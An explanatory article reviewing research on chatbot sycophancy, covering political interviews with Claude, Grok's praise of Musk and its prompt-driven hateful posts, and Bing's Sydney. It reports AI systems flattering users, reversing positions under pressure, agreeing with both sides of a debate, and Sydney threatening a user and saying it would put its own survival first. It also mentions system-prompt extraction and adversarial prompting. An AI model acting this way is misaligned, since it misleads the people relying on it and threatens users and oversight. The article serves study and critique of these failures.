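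The preference weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks. It shifted by about 13 points towards the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons, and no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share of people who refused all three advisers rose when the adviser would have more control, from 12% when it would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on the person's behalf. People can apparently welcome a different conclusion while they are still free to ignore it.

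### Praise and personal references

Agreement often comes with praise and references to the user's own life. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested these features in a chatbot that argued against a decision many users had just made. The 407 participants read about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4, and then decided again.

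The chatbot gave every participant the same prepared arguments against the experts. For some participants, it added greetings, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. For others, it explained the arguments with comparisons from the person's job, studies or hobbies. For the rest, it did both or neither.

In every group, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Neither praise nor personal references made a detectable difference to these decisions. The plain chatbot changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either praise or personal references made this change smaller, but adding both produced about the same change as the plain version.

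The participants had no earlier opinion about Harborview and nothing to lose, so giving up their first decision was easy. There was also no correct answer, and the chatbot ended its replies by encouraging them to reconsider the budget. Everyone talked to some version of the chatbot, so the experiment could not measure how many would have changed their minds just from being asked again. Still, the results show that people will accept disagreement from a chatbot that neither praises them nor mentions their lives, at least when their self-image is not at stake.

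People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had less trust in the chatbot's competence but were more likely to follow it.

### Agreement compared with no conversation

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included people who had no conversation, a group missing from the experiments on quarrels. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices or sharing a sum with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

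On average, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without a chatbot, which suggests that the one-sided arguments did not push them further in the direction they already favoured. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome beforehand, 82.3% had expected people to end up further apart.

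This effect was weaker with the more sycophantic chatbot, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had decided alone. They also found the sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This fits the ratings that Naveed and Fain collected, and it need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants compared approval with outright disapproval.

Even a slanted conversation can contain facts and objections that a person had not considered. People who leaned opposite ways moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of arguments against their side. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users also discount a chatbot's agreement because they expect it to take their side. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did, as expected if experience teaches people to discount agreement.

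How far this applies to private conflicts is uncertain. Hearing that one was right in a quarrel with a sister is more flattering than hearing arguments for an investment, and a chatbot cannot supply facts about the sister that the user has left out.

### Labels and warnings

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a warning would teach people to discount agreement, even if regular users learn to do so. They told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person, although an AI had written all the replies. Participants who believed that an AI had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower on the seven-point scale, trusted the adviser's integrity 1.09 points less, and were less inclined to ask again. But approval affected their belief that they were in the right, and their willingness to make amends, about as much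 as it did for those who thought a person had written the reply.

The label changed what people thought of the adviser but did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence. The notice about the bank's interest did not protect investors in the fund experiment either. A reader cannot tell from a "written by AI" label that the reply would probably have taken her side whatever she had done. Cheng and colleagues propose notices and lessons about this tendency but did not test any.

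Such a warning would have to lower the weight people give to agreement in particular. In the earlier example, the chatbot that sides with nearly everyone criticises 10% of people who were right and 20% of people who were wrong. If it criticises the woman, the chance that she was right falls from 50% to 33%, whereas its approval raised that chance by only three points. She would lose that information if a warning made her ignore the chatbot altogether.

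### When agreement is deserved

The human ratings that companies use for training reward agreement to some extent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of these ratings and found that the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, so the ratings don't simply reward flattery.

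Users are often right, which may explain a high rate of agreement. If 70 of 100 people who ask about a quarrel behaved reasonably, a chatbot that approves of all 100 is wrong about 30 of them, while one that criticises all 100 is wrong about 70. The rate of agreement alone cannot show whether a chatbot can distinguish people who behaved reasonably from those who did not.

Support can also matter to someone who has no doubt about the facts. Meng warns in a letter that making models less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic, and describes balancing support with disagreement as an unsolved problem, especially for vulnerable people. For example, a woman who has left a violent partner may ask whether she overreacted. She has good reason to want a clear no, and a chatbot that withheld it to avoid seeming sycophantic would give her worse advice.

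## Two political interviews with Claude

When people publish their conversations with chatbots, the replies may persuade readers who know little about what led up to them. In early 2026, two Americans with nearly opposite politics, the left-wing Vermont senator Bernie Sanders and the neo-reactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin, each published a conversation in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude came to agree with him.

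### The Sanders video

Sanders posted a nine-minute video of his conversation with Claude on YouTube on 19 March 2026. It soon had about 2.6 million views, according to *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn’t Hold Back* (2026). He began by telling Claude who he was, according to *‘Old Man Yells at Claude’* (2026), from the conservative site RedState. He then asked how much of the data AI gathers is used, and what would surprise Americans about how companies gather it.

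Claude replied that companies collect data from everywhere, including people's browsing history, their location and even how long they pause on a web page, and feed it into AI systems that build detailed profiles. When Sanders asked what the goal was, Claude answered, "Money, Senator." According to IBTimes UK (2026), Claude added that political campaigns can use such profiles to find voters with particular weaknesses, such as financial anxiety, and send them messages that other voters never see. Sanders asked how anyone could trust AI companies to protect privacy when they make money from personal information. "You really can't," Claude said, according to The Mary Sue.

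Sanders then asked about a moratorium on building new data centres, the large computing facilities that AI depends on. Claude called this a tough question. It agreed with Sanders that AI was developing faster than governments could regulate it, and said a moratorium would allow time to introduce safeguards. But it said a more targeted approach might be stronger. It suggested that the government could require explicit consent for data collection, limit which data companies may use for training, and give people the right to see and delete their information.

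Sanders objected that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on politics to prevent these safeguards. He said Claude might be right that the safeguards would be better, but they were not going to happen soon, and he asked whether a moratorium made sense given that. Claude replied, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality," and called a moratorium a pragmatic response.

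In a statement of 23 February, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office noted that he had proposed the moratorium a few months earlier. Claude had his name, but its first answer still favored a different policy, which counts against the idea that it simply told a famous politician what he wanted to hear. However, it may have had no information about the proposal if its training data ended before he made it.

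### The same subject with "Donald Trump"

The next day, Will Manidis posted a comparison on social media, which Gizmodo reported. When a user claimed to be Donald Trump, Claude described data collection as mostly harmless and Clearview, a facial recognition company, as the real problem. Manidis concluded that Claude's answer varied dramatically with who was asking.

This comparison covered data collection but not the moratorium, so it does not show what Claude would have told Trump about data centres. Manidis also wrote that Claude had admitted to Sanders that it was collecting data on a huge scale itself, but in the video Claude attributed the collection to "companies" in general.

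A single pair of replies can also differ by chance. Suppose Claude gives an alarming answer in 60% of new conversations and a mild one in 40%, regardless of who is asking. Someone who asks once as Sanders and once as Trump will get the alarming answer for Sanders and the mild one for Trump in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of attempts. Someone who makes three attempts has a 56% chance (1 − 0.76³) of getting at least one such pair to post.

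Real conversations vary too, though perhaps less than in this example. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) ran 148 five-turn conversations about contested topics twice with identical settings. The chatbot took the same final stance both times in 117 of them, or 79%. Another model wrote the user's messages as each conversation went along, which probably caused some of the variation. Even so, it would take perhaps 20 conversations under each name, with the same wording, to learn how much the name mattered, and Gizmodo reports no such repeats.

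The name may well have mattered. A chatbot can reasonably emphasise different things to different people, but what each company collects does not depend on who is asking. If the claim to be Trump changed Claude's account of those facts, one of the two men got a misleading picture.

### Agreeable or right

The technology blog Techdirt argues in *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets* that the replies showed only Claude's readiness to agree. Masnick, who wrote the article, points out that nobody outside Sanders's team knows what Claude had read before the recording started, or whether the team had changed Claude's system prompt. He considers Claude's first answer about the moratorium perfectly reasonable and the second a textbook case of sycophancy.

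To make his point, Masnick interviewed Claude about the video after telling it he was writing an article to show how silly such interviews are. Claude told him that Sanders's questions had almost certainly produced the alarming answers, and that social pressure explained the reversal. It also defended Anthropic, saying the company sells subscriptions and does not sell users' data. Masnick warns his readers to trust his interview no more than Sanders's.

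Claude's explanation of the reversal deserves the same caution, since Claude had only Masnick's description of the video and his stated purpose to work from. It may be correct, but only experiments can give grounds for believing it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was more favourable, writing in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026) that "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues." Readers replied that Claude had known it was talking to Sanders, and one asked what it would have told an equally prominent person on the other side of politics.

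Their objection is to how Sanders got the answers, while Schneier was judging whether the answers were good. A leading question can draw out a true answer. A witness who is asked "You were in Leeds that night, weren't you?" may say yes because he was. Most of what Claude said about tracking was already familiar. RedState, which mocks the video, accepts that data collection raises real concerns, and adds that Claude describing them doesn't make them any more true.

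Masnick does dispute part of the content. He argues that browsing histories and location records are mainly the business of data brokers and advertising firms, which need different rules from companies that sell access to a chatbot. Sanders had asked about information "that AI collects", and Claude accepted this description without distinguishing between the industries. Agreeableness can thus distort an answer even if each sentence in it is roughly true. Masnick adds that the profiles AI companies are building from people's chats are a concern.

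Schneier and the critics can both be right about the privacy answers. A viewer who checks them against a reliable account of the data industry will find that much of what Claude said is accurate, but the evidence is that account, which Claude only summarised. The moratorium is harder to judge because no record shows whether a pause is better than consent rules. A viewer has only the arguments and the fact that Claude first resisted and then gave in. That resistance can make Claude's eventual agreement seem more convincing, but how much the agreement should count depends on how easily models give way to weak arguments.

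### Pushing without an argument

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, measured this with eight models from different companies. They first asked each model a question without revealing any opinion. Over the next three turns, a scripted user pushed for a particular answer more and more directly. The table shows how often a model that had not given this answer at first gave it at the end.

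| What the user pushed | Models that ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easily checked factual question | 1.3% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues say the pattern depends on whether the model can check the user's claim and, if it can't, whether its training discourages agreement. Companies train models to stay neutral on contested policies, but no similar rule stops the models from endorsing a user's plans for her own life. On hard puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle themselves, compared with 3.5% when they could.

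The researchers also varied how the user pushed. In one of 13 versions, the user only repeated the answer. In the others, each push opened with a fallacy, such as an appeal to authority or popularity, or with an expression of emotion, such as despair. Across all the questions, plain repetition led to agreement more often (15.0% of conversations) than fallacies (12.9%) or emotion (13.2%). Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% first appeared after the first push, and Sanders also needed only one objection to get a concession.

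Leading questions could still be harmful despite this result. Every version indicated which answer the user wanted, so the experiment shows only that rhetoric adds nothing once the prompt includes that information. The pushes took forms like "Are you sure it isn't X?", which, unlike a bare "Are you sure?", gives the model an answer to switch to. Yang and colleagues advise users to ask a question without attaching an answer to it.

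Models also differed greatly in how often they ended up endorsing the user's side on contested policies. Grok 4.3 did so in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%, so a concession from Grok would be much more surprising. Reports of the Sanders interview rarely mention which version of Claude he used, and none give that version's concession rate.

### Arguing with a model from both sides

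Sanders gave a reason as well as repeating himself. The study by Nogueira and colleagues is closer to his conversation because its simulated users argued. It tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, gun ownership, vaccines, free will and Brazilian economic policy. For each topic, one simulated user was undecided, one supported a claim and one opposed it.

In half of the conversations, the user repeatedly asked for the model's opinion, and users who had a view stated it from the start. In the other half, the user debated without ever asking for the model's opinion. The researchers classed a model as mirroring on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the user in favour and the user against. They classed it as holding a position if it took the same side in conversations with at least two of the three users and did not take the opposite side with the third.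 The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Mirrored when asked for its opinion | Mirrored in a debate | Held a position in a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31.6% | 23.7% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% | 2.6% |
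| Median of all 13 models | 50.0% | 78.9% | 18.4% |

When two users separately debated a topic with the typical model from opposite sides, it agreed with both of them on nearly four in five topics. To someone who reads only one of these conversations, the chatbot seems persuaded by the user's arguments, and the reader can't tell that the opposite arguments would have persuaded it too.

Both Claude models resisted better than most. If Sanders used a similar one, his success is somewhat more notable than it would have been with Gemini or Llama. But Claude Opus 4.6 mirrored its users on more than a third of the topics, and the policy answer that Claude reversed in the video had been tentative at first.

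Arguments seem to move models much more than insistence does. In a separate test, Nogueira and colleagues chose topics on which a model had stayed neutral with an undecided user. When a user then argued for one side, the model agreed in 77% to 84% of conversations, depending on which model played the user. Yang and colleagues' scripted users, who gave no real reasons, got models to agree on contested policies in only 13.1% of conversations. The two studies used different models, languages and definitions of agreement, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

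The quality of the arguments mattered more when the model already had an opinion. In those cases, the strongest simulated user changed the model's opinion in 71.0% of conversations and the weakest in 58.6%. When the model started out neutral, the gap was about half as large.

Small changes in phrasing can affect a model's answers even without an argument. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kabir and colleagues in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions made models' answers less stable.

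Neither experiment tested the effect of a famous name. Users stated an opinion in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment and pushed an answer in Yang and colleagues', but none claimed to be a senator or a president. A well-known name probably affects a model partly as a stated opinion would, because the training data includes a great deal about what Sanders and Trump believe. The evidence for this is indirect, and the comparison Manidis posted is an anecdote.

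### Whether Claude had a good reason to change its mind

Good advisers change their minds when someone raises a point they had overlooked. To judge whether Claude's reversal was sycophantic, we therefore need to know whether Sanders had given it a good reason.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what looks like flattery comes from models' generally useful ability to revise their answers in light of new information in their context. Models go wrong when they give a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly. They added a statement supporting a wrong answer and varied its supposed source.

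The models followed the wrong statement more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. The researchers also told models either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would, and this made little difference. A model that agreed only to please the user should have agreed less when the user could not see the answer.

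An unsupported statement swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. But Masnick's description of a chatbot as a mirror leaves out that models also respond to evidence, and more strongly when the evidence looks better.

Reducing this tendency can also make a model reject good advice. In a further comparison, the model had first answered half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion it was then given was right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of all cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from a credible source, adopting only 27% of them, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A version of Claude that didn't give in to Sanders might also have rejected a sound correction.

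Shapira and colleagues say we should judge a change of mind by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. This standard suits the moratorium, which has no agreed right answer. Applying it means looking at the support Sanders offered.

His factual claim was broadly true. IBTimes UK reports that in August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced they were putting $100 million into a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation. Meta set aside tens of millions more for its own committee. These sums alone do not quite reach "hundreds of millions", but the industry was spending heavily.

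Sanders gave no source and no figures for particular companies, and he introduced the point with "as I'm sure you're aware". If Claude had already learned about the spending in training, Sanders was reminding it of a fact rather than giving it new evidence. The reminder could still justify a change of mind, because Claude's first answer had compared the two policies on their merits and failed to consider whether either could pass.

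The two answers are also less contradictory than critics suggest. Claude first said that targeted rules might be better than a moratorium. Sanders granted this might be true and asked what made sense if such rules could not pass. Someone can consistently prefer targeted rules to a moratorium, and a moratorium to doing nothing.

The weak point is the assumption that lobbying would stop the rules but not the moratorium. One can compare the two policies by their expected benefit:

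expected benefit = chance of passing × benefit if passed

Suppose targeted rules would do 10 units of good and a moratorium 6, and each would have a 40% chance of passing without lobbying. The expected benefits are then 4.0 for the rules and 2.4 for the moratorium. If lobbying halves both chances, the expected benefits fall to 2.0 and 1.2, and the rules are still the better policy. The moratorium is better only if lobbying reduces the rules' chance of passing much more than the moratorium's. For example, if the rules' chance falls to 10% and the moratorium's only to 30%, the expected benefits are 1.0 and 1.8.

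Sanders did not say why lobbying would hurt the rules more than a moratorium, and the industry might fight a building ban at least as hard as a consent requirement. The bill he later introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would need approval from the same Congress. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from his office, it would halt construction until strong national safeguards were in place. So the moratorium would not replace the safeguards he thought the industry could block, and it would continue indefinitely if the industry kept blocking them.

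Two arguments could have filled this gap. Cities and states can stop construction without waiting for Congress. Denver had announced a moratorium in February, and New York had passed one by August, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*. A national ban on building would also give the companies a reason to accept safeguards, since they could not expand without them. Either argument would have been a better reason for Claude to change its mind than the one Sanders gave.

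Claude said Sanders was absolutely right and called itself naive. It could have acknowledged that political feasibility mattered and that it had neglected the issue, then asked why a moratorium would fare better. Some change of mind was justified, but Claude's went further than his argument supported. This is roughly how Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy, although their experiments concerned factual questions, not policy.

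A user who opposes a moratorium could also test the lobbying point directly by telling Claude that the industry is spending hundreds of millions, that a moratorium will therefore never pass, and that modest rules are the realistic choice. If Claude called this user absolutely right too, the spending could not have determined which side Claude agreed with.

### "Redpilling Claude"

Sanders changed Claude's answer with one objection in a short conversation. In Yarvin's January 2026 post, "Redpilling Claude", long stretches of earlier conversation had moved the model towards his politics. "Redpilling" is internet slang, from the film *The Matrix*, for converting someone to a supposedly hidden truth, usually a right-wing one. Yarvin claimed to have removed a political lean built into Claude.

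He had cited Claude as evidence before. The American Spectator's *‘Claude Missed It’* recounts how he accused The New Yorker of printing a forged quotation, a 1783 toast in which George Washington and his officers wished for America to be "an Asylum to the persecuted of the earth". He posted a screenshot in which Claude could not find historical support for the toast. The article treats the toast as genuine and well known. A chatbot's failure to find a source is weak evidence that none exists.

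A long conversation can change a model's answers because the earlier turns stay in its context. After Claude has accepted a series of premises over many pages, it is more likely to build on them than to reject them all.

Nogueira and colleagues traced this build-up in a sample of their conversations. When users with an opinion asked for the model's view, the share of replies that matched the user's opinion rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth. When users debated the model instead, it rose from 41% to 78%. Yang and colleagues found instead that most concessions come at the first push, but the users in their study kept pushing the same answer without giving better reasons, while Nogueira and colleagues' users brought new arguments and adapted them to the model's replies. A long conversation probably shifts the model's replies more when each turn adds something. Neither study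 went beyond five turns, so they cannot show how much further a conversation as long as Yarvin's would shift them.

Some evidence supports the first half of Yarvin's claim, that Claude had a political lean to begin with. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Rozado gave political orientation tests to 24 AI assistants and found a consistent left-libertarian lean. In Nogueira and colleagues' own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to favour decriminalising abortion and oppose easier access to guns, even when the user took the other side. It also favoured free trade for Brazil, so not all of its positions were left-wing.

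The second half of Yarvin's claim, that the conversation removed this lean, is harder to support. Claude could give the same replies whether it had lost a left-wing bias or picked up Yarvin's views from pages of his arguments. To tell which happened, someone would have to hold an equally long conversation with Claude from the opposite side, perhaps as a committed socialist, and then ask the same questions in both. If Yarvin had removed a bias, the socialist's arguments should not move Claude just as far the other way.

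The debates in Nogueira and colleagues' study were a short version of this test. On 37% of the topics, Claude Opus 4.6 ended up agreeing with each of two users who argued opposite sides, so a right-wing user and a left-wing user could each have published their conversation and claimed that Claude had recognized the truth. On 55%, it held a position despite the arguments, which suggests that some of its leanings are hard to shift in five turns. Yarvin may have shifted them with a longer conversation, but the fact that they can change doesn't show that the new views were less biased.

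## Extreme replies from Grok and Bing, and who was responsible for them

In November 2025, Grok ranked Elon Musk above LeBron James for fitness, above Albert Einstein for intelligence and above Jesus Christ as a role model. Musk's company xAI makes Grok, and anyone on his social network X can question it publicly by mentioning @grok in a post. Musk wrote on 20 November that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into praising him. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that he did not explain how seemingly straightforward questions could count as adversarial.

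According to Musk, the cause was the user's conversation. An extreme reply can also come from the company's instructions, mainly the system prompt, or from the model's training. These causes often work together, so it is useful to ask how much each contributed.

### Plain questions and provocative ones

The simplest of the published questions did not mention Musk. The journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked Grok to give one name only for the single greatest person in modern history. Grok named Musk and added that nobody else matched his impact. MobileSyrup (2025) cites this exchange as a reason to reject Musk's explanation. Asking for only one name can make a slight preference look like a firm opinion, but it does not suggest which name to give.

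Other questions were neutral except that they offered Musk as one of two options. According to Gizmodo's *Grok Says Elon Musk Is Smarter Than Einstein*, one user asked whether he or LeBron James was fitter. Grok said James was the better athlete but gave Musk the edge in "holistic fitness" because he worked 80 to 100 hours a week. When someone asked about a fight with Mike Tyson, Grok said Tyson at his peak would overwhelm Musk physically, but that Musk might win by hacking the rules or using gadgets. In both replies, Grok changed the standard of comparison to one that favoured Musk, although the questions hadn't asked for that.

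Users wrote a third kind of question to embarrass Grok or its owner, and "adversarial prompting" is a fair description of it. Gizmodo's *11 Things Grok Says Elon Musk Does Better Than Anyone* collects replies in which Musk would be unbeatable if eating excrement became a national sport, and better than Anne Frank at hiding from the Nazis. These replies are poor evidence of how Grok would answer someone who wanted information.

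Provocation explains why Grok compared Musk with other people, but it is a weaker explanation for why Grok favored him, since Grok could have declined to compare him with Anne Frank or said no. However, people had little reason to post answers that didn't favor Musk, so the published examples probably overstate how often Grok favored him.

Suppose Grok ranked Musk first in only one of every 200 conversations. If 5,000 people tried, about 25 would get that answer, enough for a wave of screenshots, but a reporter who asked once would have a 0.5% chance of getting it. A small test by the Washington Post is therefore more informative than another dozen viral posts. Grok told the newspaper's journalists that Musk was the world's top human, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*. The journalists may have asked more than once, but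 the answer was evidently not very rare.

### Changing the name, and changing the version of Grok

One user asked Grok about the claim that the Roman Empire collapsed because its population declined. Grok agreed when he credited the claim to Musk, but said Gates was wrong when he credited it to Bill Gates. Like the replies to "Sanders" and "Trump", one such pair proves little, but VentureBeat (2025) reports that Grok was often far more critical when users replaced Musk's name with Gates's or someone else's. The wording was otherwise identical, so phrasing cannot explain the difference.

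Grok may have been looking up Musk's opinions. In July 2025, xAI disclosed that when someone asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or the company had said. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this statement on his weblog and notes that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt requiring independent analysis. Such a search could explain the answer about Rome, a subject on which Musk had been posting. It is less likely to explain the fitness ranking, unless Musk's posts suggested that he could outdo LeBron James.

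The praise also seemed to depend on which version of Grok people used. When a reporter asked the private chatbot instead of the one on X, it replied that James had a "significantly better physique" than Musk, according to The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (2025). If both versions ran the same model, the cause lay in something particular to X, such as its instructions or the posts Grok read there, though one reply is weak evidence for this. The system prompts that xAI had published did not explain the praise, and they included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs.

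The best support for Musk's account is the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which xAI published three days before his post. It reports a sycophancy test in which a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. The previous model, Grok 4, followed such suggestions 7% of the time. Grok 4.1 followed them 19% of the time when it reasoned before replying and 23% when it replied directly. A model that follows users' suggestions about three times as often would be easier to lead into praising Musk when a user plainly wanted him to win.

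But this test measures deference to the person asking. A user who asks for the greatest person in history gives no hint of an opinion to defer to, and one who neutrally names two candidates gives hardly any. xAI also ran the test with its usual system prompt, so the increase could come from the training, the prompt or both.

Grok's praise became milder after Musk's post. It had earlier ranked him first among all people, but now placed his intelligence among the top ten minds in history, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius*. Individual posts disappeared, and then the bot went offline for a time. The change came within hours, which suggests that xAI had adjusted something quicker to alter than the model's training, but the questions differed, so the milder answer does not prove this.

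### South Africa in every answer

A clearer case of the company's instructions at work occurred six months earlier. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a debunked claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised campaign, in replies to users on X. The users had asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the changing names of HBO's streaming service. When some pointed out that the reply was off topic, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject of South Africa, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

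Nobody had led Grok to the subject, and the television network CNBC got the same kind of reply when it tried Grok. Jennifer Golbeck, a professor at the University of Maryland, said it didn't matter what people were saying to Grok. In an interview published by Newsday, she concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and made it appear far more often than intended.

xAI largely confirmed this. It announced that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. Its statement essentially confirmed the leading theory, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also pointed to the system prompt, because editing it is how someone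 would change a bot's output very quickly without regard for side effects. The off-topic replies ceased within hours.

Grok gave contradictory explanations. Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* that Grok told some users its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. Grok also showed the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text of the instruction. But when CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The first explanation was close to the company's, but a reader could not tell this from the replies.

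Restoring a prompt doesn't always restore the earlier answers. In February 2025, xAI briefly instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company withdrew the instruction and blamed it on a new employee. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although the prompt had reportedly not changed again. The Decoder infers that xAI may have used other controls, such as further training. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about such controls.

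### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. By the following Tuesday, it was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. It also claimed to have identified a woman in a screenshot as a "radical leftist" celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

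Musk first wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", an explanation similar to the one he would give in November. A few days later, xAI apologised and gave a much more specific account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. xAI said that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to those the bot received, and that they stayed in place for 16 hours.

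The company had found the harmful lines by ablation, removing parts of a system and observing what changes. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others were instructions to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, these lines led Grok to write replies in the same spirit as the thread it joined, even when the thread was hateful.

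In this account, users supplied extremist posts and the instructions made Grok imitate them. Users played a smaller part than "too compliant to user prompts" implies, because Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. A person could also have asked Grok an innocent question under someone else's hateful post, and the earlier posts would have been in Grok's context.

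Outsiders could not have learned all this from the prompts that xAI began publishing after the May incident. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted at the time that the line about offending people did not appear anywhere in the history of those prompts. Over the holiday weekend, xAI had added a different public instruction, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI later blamed the old instructions, and it is unclear how much the public one contributed.

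xAI also stated that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in a post quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its experiments support only part of this. They indicate that the model did not behave this way without the old lines. They do not show what another model would have done with them. Told to be engaging and not to worry about giving offence, one model might make rude jokes and another might praise Hitler, and the difference between them would come from training. Czopek likewise considers it likely that Grok's training and the material it draws on played a part.

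The posts affected Grok's later replies. When people asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the internet and returned the MechaHitler meme. Widely shared replies can therefore influence later ones. Something similar may have happened in November, when posts about Grok's devotion to Musk were spreading on the network that Grok searches. If so, even a neutral question asked late that week was not a completely clean test.

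### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, before Grok existed, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, code-named Sydney internally, was built on a model from OpenAI. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it scolded them, threatened them or declared its love for them.

The best-documented conversation is Kevin Roose's. Roose, a technology columnist for the New York Times, talked to Bing's chatbot for about two hours and published the full transcript on 16 February with his article *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. Early on, he asked what the chatbot's "shadow self" was like, using the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the part of a personality that people hide. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free and alive. Roose kept asking about its darkest wishes. Later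 it wrote that it was called Sydney, that it was in love with him, and that he was unhappy in his marriage.

Roose acknowledged that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. His questions largely explain the talk of hidden desires, since he had asked it to describe a shadow self. They explain the declarations of love less well, because he had not asked for those and tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, the chatbot answered and then went back to declaring its love, with everything it had already written still in its context.

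Other confrontations needed much less provocation. One user asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot told him the film had not come out yet, insisted that the year was still 2022, and turned hostile when he disagreed. "You have not been a good user," it wrote. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had published the chatbot's confidential instructions, asked for its opinion of him. It found his posts on the web and called him a threat to its security. It added that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. The chatbot could not physically harm him, but someone unfamiliar with the technology could reasonably have found the message frightening.

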